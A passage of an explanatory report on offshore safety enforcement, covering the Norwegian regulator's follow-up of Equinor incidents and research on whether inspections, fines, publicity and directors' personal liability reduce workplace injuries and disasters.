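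Equinor's investigators blamed a stronger focus on cost and confirmation bias in the team that planned the job. In a later interview with the auditors, the company denied that cost pressure had contributed. The regulator's findings resembled those from four earlier incidents at Equinor installations. After two of them, at Gullfaks C and Heimdal, the regulator had ordered the company to find out why its previous remedies hadn't worked.

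| Incident | What the regulator then asked of Equinor |
|---|---|
| Snorre A, gas blowout, 2004 | Identify the reasons for the breaches and follow a dated plan |
| Gullfaks C, loss of well control, May 2010 | Assess independently why remedies after earlier incidents hadn't worked, and follow a binding plan |
| Gullfaks B, gas leak, December 2010 | No order, but an open letter to the executive in charge of Norwegian waters |
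| Heimdal, gas leak, May 2012 | Find out why earlier remedies hadn't worked at Heimdal, and make them work |
| Songa Endurance, loss of well control, 2016 | Find out why earlier remedies hadn't worked in the Troll drilling organisation, and plan how to make them work |

The regulator needed little evidence before it closed an order. It declared the Gullfaks C order fulfilled on 23 July 2012, after meetings in which Equinor described its improvements. Heimdal had leaked eight weeks earlier, and the regulator's investigation later found that the improvements hadn't had the expected effect there. The regulator closed the Heimdal order in May 2013 because Equinor said the remedies were working throughout the company, but Equinor didn't present its assessment of their effects until six months later.

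In January 2014 the regulator told the police that the Heimdal breaches could justify a penalty against the company. The regulator withdrew the statement about two weeks later, after prosecutors said the available information would make a case difficult. The police dropped the matter in May.

This sequence is weaker evidence than Goliat or Mongstad that an operator ignored what it had been told. The shared causes are broad, such as poor planning and poor understanding of risk, and the regulator pointed out that an investigation of almost any well incident will find some of them. Equinor also does most of the drilling, so it will have most of the accidents. The regulator believed that Equinor had acted on every order, and noted that well control incidents had become less common in Norway between 2004 and 2017.

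The orders were also hard to enforce because they were so general. Equinor said it struggled to derive specific measures from them. An inspector can check whether Eni has surveyed a platform's electric motors, but there is no obvious test of whether a large company has learned from an accident. After the Songa Endurance incident, the regulator at least went to the rig to see what had changed. Its audit in September 2017 found greater awareness of well control but also four breaches, including inadequate risk analyses. Equinor had meanwhile cut the number of rigs on the field from four to three, so each had to drill faster.

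### Nyhamna

The Nyhamna gas plant had many incidents, but none of the auditors' main examples of unrepaired faults came from there. Shell was expanding the plant while it kept running. Incidents linked to the construction rose from 8 in 2014 to 34 in 2015, then fell to 4 in 2017 as the project wound down. Incidents in ordinary operation stayed between 7 and 10 a year, so the jump was probably due more to the amount of building work, with hazards such as falling objects, than to a failure to repair known faults.

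In April 2015 a trade union reported that workers had too little say in safety and that there was a culture of fear. An audit published the next month found that safety representatives lacked training and couldn't explain which areas they covered. Two audits in 2015 recorded breaches of the rules on involving employees, but when inspectors returned in February 2016, they found improvements and recorded only an improvement point.

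The quick return visit may explain some of this success. The kind of fault may too, since training safety representatives costs far less than stripping the insulation from a refinery's pipes. The improvement is also less certain than it looks. The chief safety representative had been dismissed before the inspectors came back, so they spoke to a successor. By the time of the auditors' interviews, one union was satisfied with conditions at the plant, but another said the safety representatives still had little influence.

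### Why a written assurance was often enough

The regulator acknowledged that companies sometimes give repairs a low priority when they set their budgets. Its own procedures made this easier, because a company could report a repair as done, or merely planned, with little risk that anyone would check.

In the earlier invented example, postponing a repair saved an operator £240,000 a year. If the operator falsely tells the regulator that it has made the repair, and inspectors check such claims every four years, it saves £960,000 before they find out. If they check every year, it saves only £240,000, but it still gains if the only consequence is another finding. At Goliat before autumn 2017, the regulator had not made enough checks or applied enough pressure to resolve the issue of ignition sources.

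Even when inspectors visited, companies had ways to influence what they saw. The regulator usually announced its audits well in advance, by nearly three months in one case. In five years it made only two unannounced audits, both about pay and working conditions. It also encouraged companies to send an observer to interviews with employees. Some unions said workers didn't always dare to speak openly in front of someone management had chosen, although the regulator also met safety representatives without an observer. Other unions and the employers found observers useful for coordinating visits and clearing up misunderstandings.

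The auditors were more positive about how the regulator dealt with incidents and reports from workers. They reviewed 95 reports of concern and found that it generally handled them well. Its official archive didn't record the outcome of 12% of the cases they could assess, but its internal system had an outcome for all of them. Handling these reports well matters because workers sometimes told the regulator things their employers had not. For example, it had received five reports about the Goliat platform's electrical system before it gave consent for the platform.

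The system still depended on companies to report incidents. Inspectors found several that companies had failed to report, including a gas leak on the Kristin platform. The regulator didn't think such failures were widespread.

The ministry could not notice these weaknesses because, when it asked the regulator to show how its supervision affected companies, the regulator relied on what the companies said at annual meetings. Hauglie agreed that this information had been inadequate, and the regulator commissioned user surveys in 2018 to improve it. The British review of the 2015 Regulations also relied on opinion. Surveys may show how companies experience supervision, but checking a sample of supposedly completed repairs would test more directly whether operators had corrected the faults.

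### The case for trusting the companies

The Petroleum Safety Authority explained its approach in its response to the audit. Before 1985, Norway had detailed rules and an authority that concentrated on inspection. The regulator argued that companies under that system did only enough to satisfy the inspectors and, to some extent, avoided responsibility for controlling their own operations. Equinor raised a similar worry about the closer supervision at Mongstad after 2016, saying that if the regulator went too far into the details, people might no longer know who was responsible for decisions.

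Anne Myhrvold, director general of the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, defended the principle in *Honestly speaking*, an interview in the regulator's own journal. "Unless we as the regulator can rely on the companies, the model will collapse," she said. She regarded Goliat as a rare exception and thought companies often corrected faults faster through dialogue than under formal orders. Hauglie added that using sanctions sparingly can help the regulator send a stronger signal when it no longer trusts a company.

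No regulator can check every repair on 85 producing fields, so it has to trust operators to some extent. But Goliat counts against holding sanctions in reserve. The regulator already trusted Eni less than it normally trusts an operator, which is why it brought in Equinor, yet it didn't stop production until autumn 2017. The auditors recommended that the regulator check more repairs according to risk and use stronger sanctions when needed, though they didn't ask Norway to abandon its model.

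### What changed after the audit

Myhrvold accepted that the regulator had sometimes failed to use its powers when it should have. It would now demand better documentation from companies, check more often whether they had corrected their breaches, and use orders and shutdowns more deliberately. Some of this was already under way because a 2018 government white paper had asked for a "strong and clear" regulator. The ministry later commissioned the consultancy Safetec to evaluate the regulator against that expectation in *Evaluering av Petroleumstilsynet*.

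The criticism also influenced the regulator's plans. According to the Petroleum Safety Authority's *Annual Report PSA 2019*, the regulator used the auditors' findings as a yardstick for many of its activities that year. These are the regulator's own descriptions of its intentions and work, so they are only weak evidence that companies began to repair faults sooner.

Operators still sometimes fail to put faults right. In January 2026 the regulator issued an order to Macro Offshore, which had not sufficiently addressed earlier faults. One order can't show whether such failures have become more or less common, and a regulator that follows up on more faults should expect to find more that companies haven't fixed.

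## What do inspections, fines and publicity add?

Norway's regulator never used its power to impose coercive fines, so its record can't show how oil companies would have responded to them. Britain prosecutes offshore operators too rarely for us to learn much from its record either. Most research on inspections and fines comes from ordinary workplaces, especially American factories, where injuries are common enough to count. Two reviews of this research seem to reach different conclusions about whether fines work.

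### Why the two reviews disagree

Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues (2016) screened 11,947 publications and kept 43 studies for *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety*. They found strong evidence that inspections that lead to a penalty or a citation (a formal record of a breach) reduce injuries, according to the Institute for Work & Health, the Canadian research centre where Tompa works. They also found moderate evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect on injuries.

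The Cochrane review *Inspections to prevent occupational diseases and injuries* (2013) included 23 studies and concluded that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but probably not in the short term. It found the effect of fines uncertain and rated the quality of the evidence as low to very low.

Both reviews stop in 2013, so newer research doesn't explain the difference. The number of studies doesn't explain it either, because Tompa and colleagues also covered subjects such as smoking bans and awareness campaigns, and six of the studies in the Cochrane review were about the opinions of workers or employers.

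Much of the difference comes from how the reviewers graded the evidence. Tompa and colleagues used a "best-evidence synthesis", in which reviewers give most weight to the better studies and assess how consistent their findings are. Cochrane marked the evidence down because the results were inconsistent and because most of the studies were observational, meaning that researchers only tracked firms the regulator had chosen for its own reasons. Regulators don't hand out fines at random, so Cochrane was very unlikely to give research on fines a high grade.

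The reviewers also made different comparisons. Cochrane's main result covers inspections both with and without penalties, so it would understate the benefit of penalties if inspections without them achieve nothing. When Cochrane's reviewers looked at penalties separately, they found possible short-term gains in small firms. The two reviews therefore differ more in how certain their findings are than in the direction of the effect they found.

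Cochrane's caution about fines seems justified, because inspectors penalise the firms where they find something wrong. Suppose they visit 100 factories and fine the 30 where they find dangerous machines. All 30 repair the machines, but only because an inspector has pointed out the danger. Injuries then fall at the fined factories and stay the same at the other 70, which had nothing to repair. A researcher who compares the two groups will wrongly attribute the fall in injuries to the fines.

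*Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled 12 studies and estimated that inspected workplaces had a 25% lower risk of injury, with a margin of error from 3% to 43%. The two most recent studies alone give an estimate of 11%. Results varied so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to any particular industry.

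Schubert and colleagues also cite research in which high penalties improved safety and low ones didn't, and in which inspections that led to orders achieved more than those that didn't. An order resembles a British improvement notice, so notices may achieve something without a fine, though again inspectors issue orders where they have found faults.

### Inspections by lottery

Researchers can avoid much of this problem if firms are chosen for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 Californian workplaces that the regulator had picked at random with 409 similar ones. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the others (95% confidence interval about 2% to 18%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no evidence that inspections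 harmed employment or sales.

Despite its title, the study wasn't a full experiment, because the researchers didn't know which firms had been in the draw and had to build a comparison group by matching firms on features such as industry and region. The U.S. Department of Labor, in an appraisal with the same title, therefore rates the evidence as moderate, though it notes that injury trends in the two groups were similar before the inspections.

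A federal programme comes closer to a true experiment because it chose workplaces for inspection by lottery. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, drew them from a group with some of the country's highest injury rates. According to Arnold Ventures, a foundation that supported the research, the trial covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. In the analysis planned in advance, selection for inspection reduced injuries that kept people off work by 3% over that year and the next three. Inspectors reached only about 80% of the selected workplaces, so an actual inspection reduced these injuries by an estimated 4%, or 0.8 injuries. The result narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, at 7%.

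The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. This figure is more favourable partly because it covers a longer period, and probably also because it adjusts for the 24% of unselected workplaces that OSHA inspected within the next three years anyway. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so the agency spent roughly $1,400 to $4,250 for each serious injury prevented, depending on which estimate is right.

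Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces just above and just below the past injury rate that OSHA used as a cutoff for targeting inspections in the same programme. The two groups were very similar, but those above the cutoff were more likely to be inspected. Li and Singleton estimate that an inspection prevented 1.6 cases of lost time, restricted work or job transfer per 100 full-time workers.

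All of these studies measure the combined effect of an inspection and any citations or fines that followed, so none can show what fines add on their own. *Occupational health and safety regulatory interventions to improve the work environment*, a map of research from developed countries, counts 21 studies of inspections and only five of sanctions.

Companies may also improve only where inspectors have been. Schubert and colleagues describe American research in which inspecting one site didn't necessarily make a company's other sites safer. In another study, companies that had broken the rules in one state later committed fewer violations there but more in other states. This is worrying for an industry where the same companies work under several national regulators.

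The Institute for Work & Health reports moderate evidence that the first inspection improves compliance the most. HSE has inspected many of the same platforms for decades, so another visit to one may add less than a first visit to a factory.

### Rules that require a plan

Since July 1991, California has required employers to run an Injury and Illness Prevention Program, which means they must look for hazards and correct them. This planning rule applied to all the firms in the Californian study, inspected or not, so the 9.4% fall is an estimate of what an inspection adds to a rule of this kind.

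*An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program*, a study by Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues (2012) for the research organisation RAND, found that the rule reduced injuries only at businesses that inspectors had cited for breaking its more specific requirements, Medical Xpress (2012) reports. Injuries there fell by at least 20% over two years, but inspectors found such violations in only 5% of inspections, according to Safety+Health's *California's IIPP reduces injuries among cited employers*. Mendeloff thought the rule had limited effect mainly because inspectors often went no further than reading the employer's written document.

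Some of the 20% fall might have happened anyway if inspectors tended to visit firms after an unusually bad year. But Mendeloff's explanation fits what happened at Mongstad, where the Norwegian regulator audited Equinor's management systems and missed the state of its pipes.

A study of pollution offers more encouraging evidence on planning rules. In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws that made plants review their processes and plan how to reduce the risk from toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 American manufacturing plants and found that those under these laws cut their toxic releases by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to change their processes to create less pollution.

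The plants reported these releases themselves, which weakens the evidence. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of pollution planning, notes that better monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Pollution is also easier to target than explosions, because a plant can measure its releases every year.

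### Publicity

In May 2009, OSHA's head office told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff, which was $40,000 or $45,000 depending on the region. The releases went to local newspapers and trade publications. Workplaces just above the cutoff were probably similar to those just below it, but usually only those above it got a press release. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used the cutoff to measure how publicity about one workplace affected others.

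*Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that similar workplaces within about five kilometres had 73% fewer violations after a press release, and that injuries also fell. Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match one press release's effect on compliance. An earlier version of the paper (Johnson, 2017) gave a conservative figure of at least 40, so the estimate depends a good deal on the method.

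Workplaces improved only in areas where unions were strong. Johnson's explanation is that bad publicity helps workers demand safer conditions, and employers act to avoid a costly dispute. If so, publicity might work well in Norway, where unions told the regulator about problems at Nyhamna and Mongstad, but less well where workers have little bargaining power.

Investors can also respond to publicity. After the Upper Big Branch disaster killed 29 coal miners in West Virginia in April 2010, Congress required mining companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, to include their safety violations in their financial reports. The mine safety regulator already published these records on its website, so the law only made them easier for investors to notice.

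Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared mines owned by the 151 affected companies with other mines. Citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries fell by 13%. Labour productivity also fell, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. This is some evidence that the mines changed how they worked.

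The disaster itself might have frightened large companies more than small ones. To test this, Christensen and colleagues looked at a 2006 law that followed similar accidents but applied to every mine, and found no difference in how the two groups responded. They also found that share prices fell by 0.41% on average when companies announced that inspectors had found an imminent danger. For a company worth $1 billion, that is a loss of $4.1 million. Directors paid partly in shares would also lose money.

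Offshore, this kind of pressure would require safety records that outsiders can compare between companies. HSE did not score its leadership inspections, so investors and workers had little basis for comparison. Publicity also gives companies a reason to report fewer leaks if they expect bad headlines after each one. Publishing inspectors' findings, as both American schemes mainly did, reduces the risk of underreporting.

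### From everyday injuries to explosions

Most of these studies count everyday injuries, such as falls and strained backs. It is uncertain whether their results apply to rare disasters, but there is good reason to think enforcement matters more for disasters. A factory that leaves a machine unguarded will soon have to pay for injuries, so it has a reason to fit a guard even if no inspector comes. An operator that leaves a gas detector broken may have no accident to pay for in 20 years. A penalty for the broken detector gives the operator a reason to fix it sooner.

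Some of the results also cover serious harm. In California, the cost of injuries fell by a larger percentage than the number of injuries, so the average cost per injury fell by about 18%. This suggests that inspections prevented severe injuries as well as minor ones, although the estimates for both cost and number have wide margins of error. Johnson's 2017 paper also found that publicity reduced the number of OSHA inspections prompted by a death or another very serious accident nearby.

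On the other hand, an inspector can easily see a missing guard but may miss corrosion under insulation or a valve that closes too slowly. A company under pressure may spend its money on whatever inspectors notice. If it moves maintenance staff from shutdown valves to handrails, injuries may fall while the risk of an explosion rises. Workers in some of Cochrane's studies doubted that inspections were effective, saying that employers could fix violations temporarily to mislead inspectors.

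Researchers cannot settle whether inspections prevent disasters by counting disasters. A study comparing equal groups of inspected and uninspected installations would need about 1,850 disasters in the uninspected group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 9% fall.

The closest offshore research comes from the Gulf of Mexico, where inspectors check platforms against a detailed list of requirements. When bad weather keeps some inspectors' helicopters from reaching their platforms, those inspectors join colleagues going elsewhere. Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen (2013), in *The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence*, used these weather-driven changes in team size to study 2,008 inspections between October 2003 and September 2010. They estimate that adding an inspector led to 0.25 more whole-platform shutdowns per inspection, compared with an average of 0.03.

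The effect on safety is much less clear. Adding an inspector appeared to prevent 0.147 incidents, such as spills, explosions and injuries, in the following six months. But the average platform had only 0.055 incidents in that time, so the estimate implies an impossible fall of more than 100%. Its margin of error also includes zero. The study is good evidence that larger teams impose tougher sanctions, but it doesn't show whether those sanctions prevented accidents.

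Research on American pipelines tests fines more directly. In *Pipeline Performance and Safety in a Federal System*, Stafford (2017) found that fines were the states' most effective tool for enforcing the rules on natural gas pipelines and significantly reduced incidents and property damage. Her earlier study of federal enforcement, *Will Additional Federal Enforcement Improve the Performance of Pipelines in the U.S.?* (Stafford, 2013), didn't find that inspections or fines improved the performance of the largest operators, though the number of cases the federal government opened against an operator did make a difference on many measures. Fines can apparently reduce major accident risks in some settings, but not reliably.

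### What a fine costs an oil company

Fines might fail with large operators partly because they are small. On 22 January 2023 Jason Thomas, a crane operator on the Valaris 121 rig, died when he fell through a gap in the deck into the North Sea. Waves had dislodged a panel of grating that wasn't secured to the manufacturer's specifications, and later inspections hadn't covered how the clips were deployed. On 18 May 2026 a court in Aberdeen fined Ensco Offshore UK £267,000, plus a £20,025 surcharge, Baird Maritime reports.

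A company with a yearly revenue of £100 million takes in that total of £287,025 in about a day, and one with a revenue of £1 billion does so in two and a half hours.

Fines elsewhere have been larger, but still small compared with the cost of lost production. In 2014 the American offshore regulator imposed a civil penalty of $1.23 million, which *Offshore Companies Face Surge in BSEE Enforcement Actions and Penalties* (Liskow & Lewis, 2016) called unprecedented. According to a government estimate cited by Muehlenbachs and colleagues, shutting down a large platform costs its operator over $900,000 a day, so the penalty was equivalent to less than a day and a half of lost production.

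In the earlier example of a postponed repair, the operator expected to gain £40,000 a year by waiting, not counting sanctions. It would therefore make the repair only if it expected sanctions to cost more than that. The table shows how likely each sanction would have to be to outweigh that gain, with dollar amounts converted at the May 2026 exchange rate.

| Sanction | Cost to the operator | Yearly chance needed to make repair pay |
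|---|---|---|
| Ensco's fine and surcharge | £287,025 | 14% |
| The 2014 American penalty | about £920,000 | 4.4% |
| A week's shutdown of a large platform | about £4.7 million | 0.9% |

A British operator with a neglected repair has little reason to expect a 14% chance of prosecution, since HSE brought no offshore prosecutions in 2024 and the Ensco case followed a death. A fine that comes only after an accident adds slightly to the accident's cost, which was already £2 billion in the example. It does almost nothing to influence an operator that underestimates the chance of an accident. To change that operator's decision, the regulator has to penalise the fault before anyone gets hurt.

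Safety may also improve without bigger fines. Ensco replaced all plastic grating across its fleet with steel after Thomas's death, so a company may respond strongly to an accident for reasons other than the fine. Schubert and colleagues also describe an American study that linked lower death rates to inspections and advisory visits, but not to higher average penalties.

Shutdowns may be a better penalty for offshore operators than fines. They cost more on platforms that earn more, and they take effect at once. In the Gulf, production can't resume until a follow-up inspection has confirmed the repair, whereas the Norwegian regulator often accepted a letter. But only about 2.4% of production inspections in the Gulf ended with a whole-platform shutdown. Platform staff also reportedly tried to talk inspectors out of recording violations, with personal appeals such as "there goes my bonus".

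## What does personal liability for directors add?

Because shareholders pay a company's fines, campaigners have long wanted directors to be personally accountable for safety. British prosecutors can already charge a director whose neglect led to a company's offence, so the debate in Britain has been about whether directors should also have a duty to take active steps for safety.

So far Britain has preferred voluntary guidance. In 2001 the Health and Safety Commission, then HSE's parent body, began advising organisations to make one board member responsible for health and safety. The government asked for a review of the evidence in 2005, according to HSE. In July 2007, when Parliament passed the corporate manslaughter law, ministers rejected union calls to make directors personally liable, as Building's *Union criticises government for failing to introduces statutory duties on company directors*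 reports. That October the Commission and the Institute of Directors published new voluntary guidance. It said directors who followed it "will normally be doing enough" to help their organisations meet their duties, according to Brightmine's *All aboard, but where will the directors' guidance end up?*.

The main evidence for the voluntary approach was a series of surveys of large public and private organisations. HSE's *Health and safety responsibilities of company directors and management board members* reports that the share of organisations saying their board directed health and safety rose from 58% in 2001 to 66% in 2003 and 79% in 2005.

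These survey answers can't show that guidance worked. A company could say its board "directs" safety whether the board reviewed the maintenance backlog every month or had safety on its agenda once a year. By 2005 most large companies knew which answer the regulator hoped for. There was no comparison group without guidance. Parliament was also considering a corporate manslaughter law at the time, so some boards may have acted because they expected legislation. The surveys also didn't measure whether safety improved.

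The construction union UCATT also disputed the 79% figure, saying it applied only to a few very large companies, with more than 4,000 employees. It said 44% of companies overall had appointed a director responsible for safety.

The surveys supported the union's side on one point. Most of the directors and managers thought it would be useful to define directors' duties in law, although few suggested this unprompted. Only a small minority volunteered that such a law might discourage people from becoming directors or turn safety into an exercise in managing liability. Their general lack of alarm deserves some weight because the duty would have affected them, although the question was hypothetical.

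### The 25% claim

UCATT commissioned the Centre for Corporate Accountability, a campaign group, to make the case for a positive duty. StrategicRisk's *Report by the CCA says HSE arguments for voluntary director guidance* says the group put the average fall in injuries "as a result of director action" at 25%. That figure describes companies whose directors acted on safety for any reason. Personnel Today's *Adopting statutory health and safety duties for directors would save lives* misreported it as a 25% reduction in accidents where statutory duties were adopted, which would have been powerful evidence for such duties.

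By UCATT's own figure, 44% of companies already have a director in charge of safety. If a new law persuaded half of the remaining 56% to follow, and injuries fell by 25% at those companies, the national total would fall by 0.28 × 25% = 7%, assuming all companies start with equal numbers of injuries. Even 7% may be too high, because it assumes that a reluctant director achieves as much as a willing one. Directors who took up safety without a legal duty probably cared about it more, or had more money to spend on it.

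HSE asked two academics, James and Wright, to examine the research behind this dispute. *Directors' responsibilities for health and safety* covered published work by the campaigners, the consultancy Greenstreet Berman and HSE's own laboratory. But no such review could measure the effect of a positive duty in Britain, because Britain had never had one.

The campaigners also cited HSE research in which 61% of duty holders agreed that individuals' belief that they could go to prison is essential or important for enforcement to deter. This shows what companies thought would influence them, but to find out whether liability changes the number of injuries, researchers need a legal change that affected some companies and not others.

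### A court ruling in Delaware

In the American case *Gantler v. Stephens*, a shareholder of First Niles Financial, a small financial company, accused its managers of sabotaging takeover bids. One of the managers, the treasurer, did not sit on the board. The law had been unclear until 27 January 2009, when the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that executives who are not directors owe shareholders the same duties of loyalty and care as directors do.

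Shen, Yerramilli and Zou (2021), in *Executive Fiduciary Duties and Workplace Safety*, tested whether this made workplaces safer. They expected an effect because shareholders can sue managers on the company's behalf for losses the managers caused (a "derivative suit"), and safety failures can lead to such suits. After the Upper Big Branch mine disaster, shareholders of the mine's owner, Massey Energy, sued its directors and its chief compliance officer, who wasn't on the board.

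Many American companies incorporate in Delaware but operate elsewhere, so the ruling applied to a factory in Ohio if a Delaware company owned it. The researchers matched each such workplace with one in the same industry whose owner was incorporated in another state. They matched on size, working hours, unusual events such as strikes, and the recent change in injury rates. Then they followed both groups from 2006 to 2011 and calculated:

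effect = (change in injury rate at Delaware companies' workplaces) − (change at the matched workplaces)

After the ruling, injuries per 100 full-time workers fell by 0.64 more at the Delaware companies than at the others, which is about 8% of the sample average of 8.1. Injuries serious enough to cause time off, restricted work or a job transfer fell by about 11%.

This method assumes that the gap between the two groups would have stayed the same without the ruling. Researchers usually check this by looking for changes in the gap before the ruling. The table shows how the gap had changed since 2006.

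| Year | Change in the gap since 2006, injuries per 100 full-time workers | Significant at the usual 5% threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | +0.09 | No |
| 2008 | −0.46 | No |
| 2009 (year of the ruling) | −0.20 | No |
| 2010 | −1.21 | Yes |
| 2011 | −1.03 | No, only at 10% |

The pattern broadly supports the researchers' conclusion, since the clear drop comes a year after the ruling. But they chose the comparison workplaces partly because their injury rates were changing similarly just before the ruling, which made the check easier to pass. The Delaware companies were also already doing somewhat better in 2008. Measured from that year, the 2010 improvement is 0.76 rather than 1.21.

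A more convincing test compares the Delaware companies with each other. The ruling should have mattered little where an executive responsible for risk already sat on the board, because directors already owed these duties. Shen and colleagues found almost no change in injuries at those companies. Where no such executive was on the board, injuries fell by about 0.84 per 100 workers. The fall was larger where these executives were highly paid relative to the chief executive, which the researchers used as a sign of power. It was also larger where the company already had a formal system for managing risk, and smaller where the company was short of money.

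The financial crisis struck in the middle of the study and is a rival explanation, but Shen and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how profits, share returns or employment changed. They also used a separate rating that flags companies recently penalised for deliberate safety breaches or involved in a major safety controversy. About 24% of companies were flagged. After the ruling, that share fell by 7.5 percentage points more among Delaware companies than in the comparison group, and the result held when they excluded 2008 to 2010.

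That rating also helps address possible underreporting. Employers supplied the injury figures themselves, and an executive who fears a lawsuit has a reason to record fewer injuries. The penalties and public controversies behind the rating are harder to hide.

None of these checks solves the problem that only one state in the study changed its law. Anything else that happened to Delaware companies in 2009 would look like an effect of the ruling, and the usual methods tend to understate the margin of error when there is only one such state. The size of the effect is also a little suspicious. A ruling about a takeover appears to have reduced injuries about as much as the random inspections in California did, although those inspectors went to the workplaces and looked for hazards.

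If the effect is real, it applies only partly to an oil platform. The executives answered to shareholders, so the ruling protected workers only as far as their injuries cost the company money. A disaster that bankrupts the operator also harms people on whose behalf shareholders have no reason to sue. The study also counted everyday injuries, which give managers quicker feedback than a slowly corroding pipe does.

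Gong, Guo and Wang (2023) studied the same subject using state laws that made it harder for shareholders to bring derivative suits against directors. Shen and colleagues stress that the two studies concern different people. Outside directors typically meet a few times a year and may never hear of an injury that managers don't report, while executives run the operation every day. A law that applies only to directors may therefore leave out the people best placed to fix a fault.

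### Whom British prosecutors convict

The government added an exemption for individuals to the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 while the bill was going through Parliament, according to the Open University's *Corporate Killing With Impunity*. Prosecutors therefore have to charge directors under other laws.

Prosecutors rarely use the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which covers England and Wales, lists 40 prosecutions and 29 convictions from 2011 to 2023 in *Prosecutions relating to Corporate Manslaughter*. The safety campaigner Holder obtained a later reply, reported in *Deadly oversight* (2024), that raised the totals to 43 prosecutions and 32 convictions. Since then at least three more organisations have pleaded guilty, including UK Athletics and a day nursery, according to Kingsley Napley's *Corporate Manslaughter*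 (2026). Northern Ireland had another five convictions by 2021, so the United Kingdom has had at least 40 convictions in total.

There have been fewer corporate manslaughter prosecutions than the government predicted, though perhaps not many fewer. It expected 10 to 13 extra prosecutions a year, which it equated with 3–4% of deaths at work. Roper (2022) points out in *The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* that deaths then fell to an average of 145 a year. At 3–4% of those, she would expect 40 to 60 prosecutions over the decade from 2011, and she counts 42 across the United Kingdom.

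Most of the convicted companies were small, which is more troubling for anyone hoping to influence oil executives. Roper found that 86% had a turnover of £10 million or less. The first company convicted, Cotswold Geotechnical, employed eight people. Its only director had been on site shortly before an unsupported pit collapsed on a geologist, and HSE had already warned the company about such pits. In a case like that, it is obvious which senior manager was responsible. By April 2021 courts had convicted just one large company, CAV Aerospace, with a turnover of £73 million. Of the 13 prosecutions that failed, five were against large or very large organisations.

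Roper thinks the choice of charges matters more than the requirement to prove that senior management played a substantial part in the breach, which critics usually blame. A safety offence is easier to prove, and HSE wins about 92% of its prosecutions, so the CPS has less reason to risk a manslaughter trial. In several of the failed cases, prosecutors left the manslaughter charge unresolved once a large company pleaded guilty to a safety offence. Large companies can also pay for a much better defence. One hospital trust spent nearly £500,000 defeating its charge.

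Scotland, the centre of Britain's offshore industry, had not brought a single case under the Act when Roper wrote.

Directors are more exposed than the Act's exemption suggests, but mostly to lesser charges. In the 25 cases in Northumbria University's *Corporate Manslaughter cases*, courts convicted a director of manslaughter in two and of a health and safety offence in ten. In 13 cases, prosecutors brought individual manslaughter charges but did not pursue them. This fits the bargaining Roper describes, although some of those charges may have been weak.

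The sentences can be severe. Gillian Leivers, who ran the food recycling company Greenfeeds, received 13 years in prison after two workers drowned in a tanker of pig feed. Her husband, the managing director, received 20 months. Two directors in Birmingham went to prison for nine months after an overloaded wall fell and killed five agency workers. Holder found only nine cases of imprisonment in HSE's database of convictions, but the database is incomplete and leaves out the Leivers sentences.

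It is unclear whether any of this has deterred anyone. Deaths at work in Britain later fell to about 136 a year, from 247 in 2006/07, the last reporting year before Parliament passed the Act. Roper, who thinks critics have been unfair to the Act, says nobody can prove that it caused the decline. Death rates had already been falling for decades, and fewer people now work in heavy industry.

The earlier example of a director with a bonus shows why the frequency of prosecution matters. Delaying a repair earned that director £4,800 a year, against an expected personal loss of £600 from an accident, for a net gain of £4,200. If the director would pay £500,000 to avoid a conviction, liability makes repair the better choice only when the yearly chance of conviction exceeds £4,200 ÷ £500,000, or 0.84% (about 1 in 120). In construction, 347 workers died in the five years to 2006/07, and prosecutors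 charged 13 directors or senior managers. Charges were therefore rare even after a death, and a director who only postpones a repair faces a far smaller chance of being charged.

Since June 2026 prosecutors have also been able to use section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which makes an organisation guilty of an offence when one of its senior managers commits it while acting within the scope of their authority. The law firm Kingsley Napley expects this to allow manslaughter charges against companies where the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 would be hard to use. Because a manager's conviction can now lead to the company's, prosecutors have a reason to investigate managers in large companies, but the companies also have a reason to defend them.

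### Positive duties in Australia and New Zealand

A positive duty on directors should make it easier to prosecute those at large companies, because the prosecutor can start with what the director failed to do. Most Australian states have had such a duty since about 2012, but it has produced fewer results than supporters might have hoped.

*Industrial manslaughter laws* (Roth, 2024), a research paper for the New South Wales parliament, describes the state's most serious safety offence, Category 1. It applies when someone with a safety duty exposes a person to a risk of death or serious injury through recklessness or, since 2020, gross negligence. No one has to be hurt. Between January 2012 and September 2023 the state secured four Category 1 convictions, all of companies. The largest fine was A$2.025 million.

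Three of those cases followed deaths. In the fourth, a quarry blast threw rock close to 11 spectators but hit none of them. The court fined the company 300,000 dollars and the manager in charge of the blasting 22,500 dollars for a lesser offence. Deterring disasters requires prosecutions like this one, which punish people for creating a danger before it kills anyone.

Several states concluded that they needed heavier penalties. Between 2017 and early 2024, six states and territories created offences of industrial manslaughter, with maximum sentences such as 25 years in prison. By February 2024 there had been four successful prosecutions. Courts sentenced an individual to five years in prison, suspended after 18 months, in one case and fined a company 3 million dollars in another. New South Wales created its own offence later that year.

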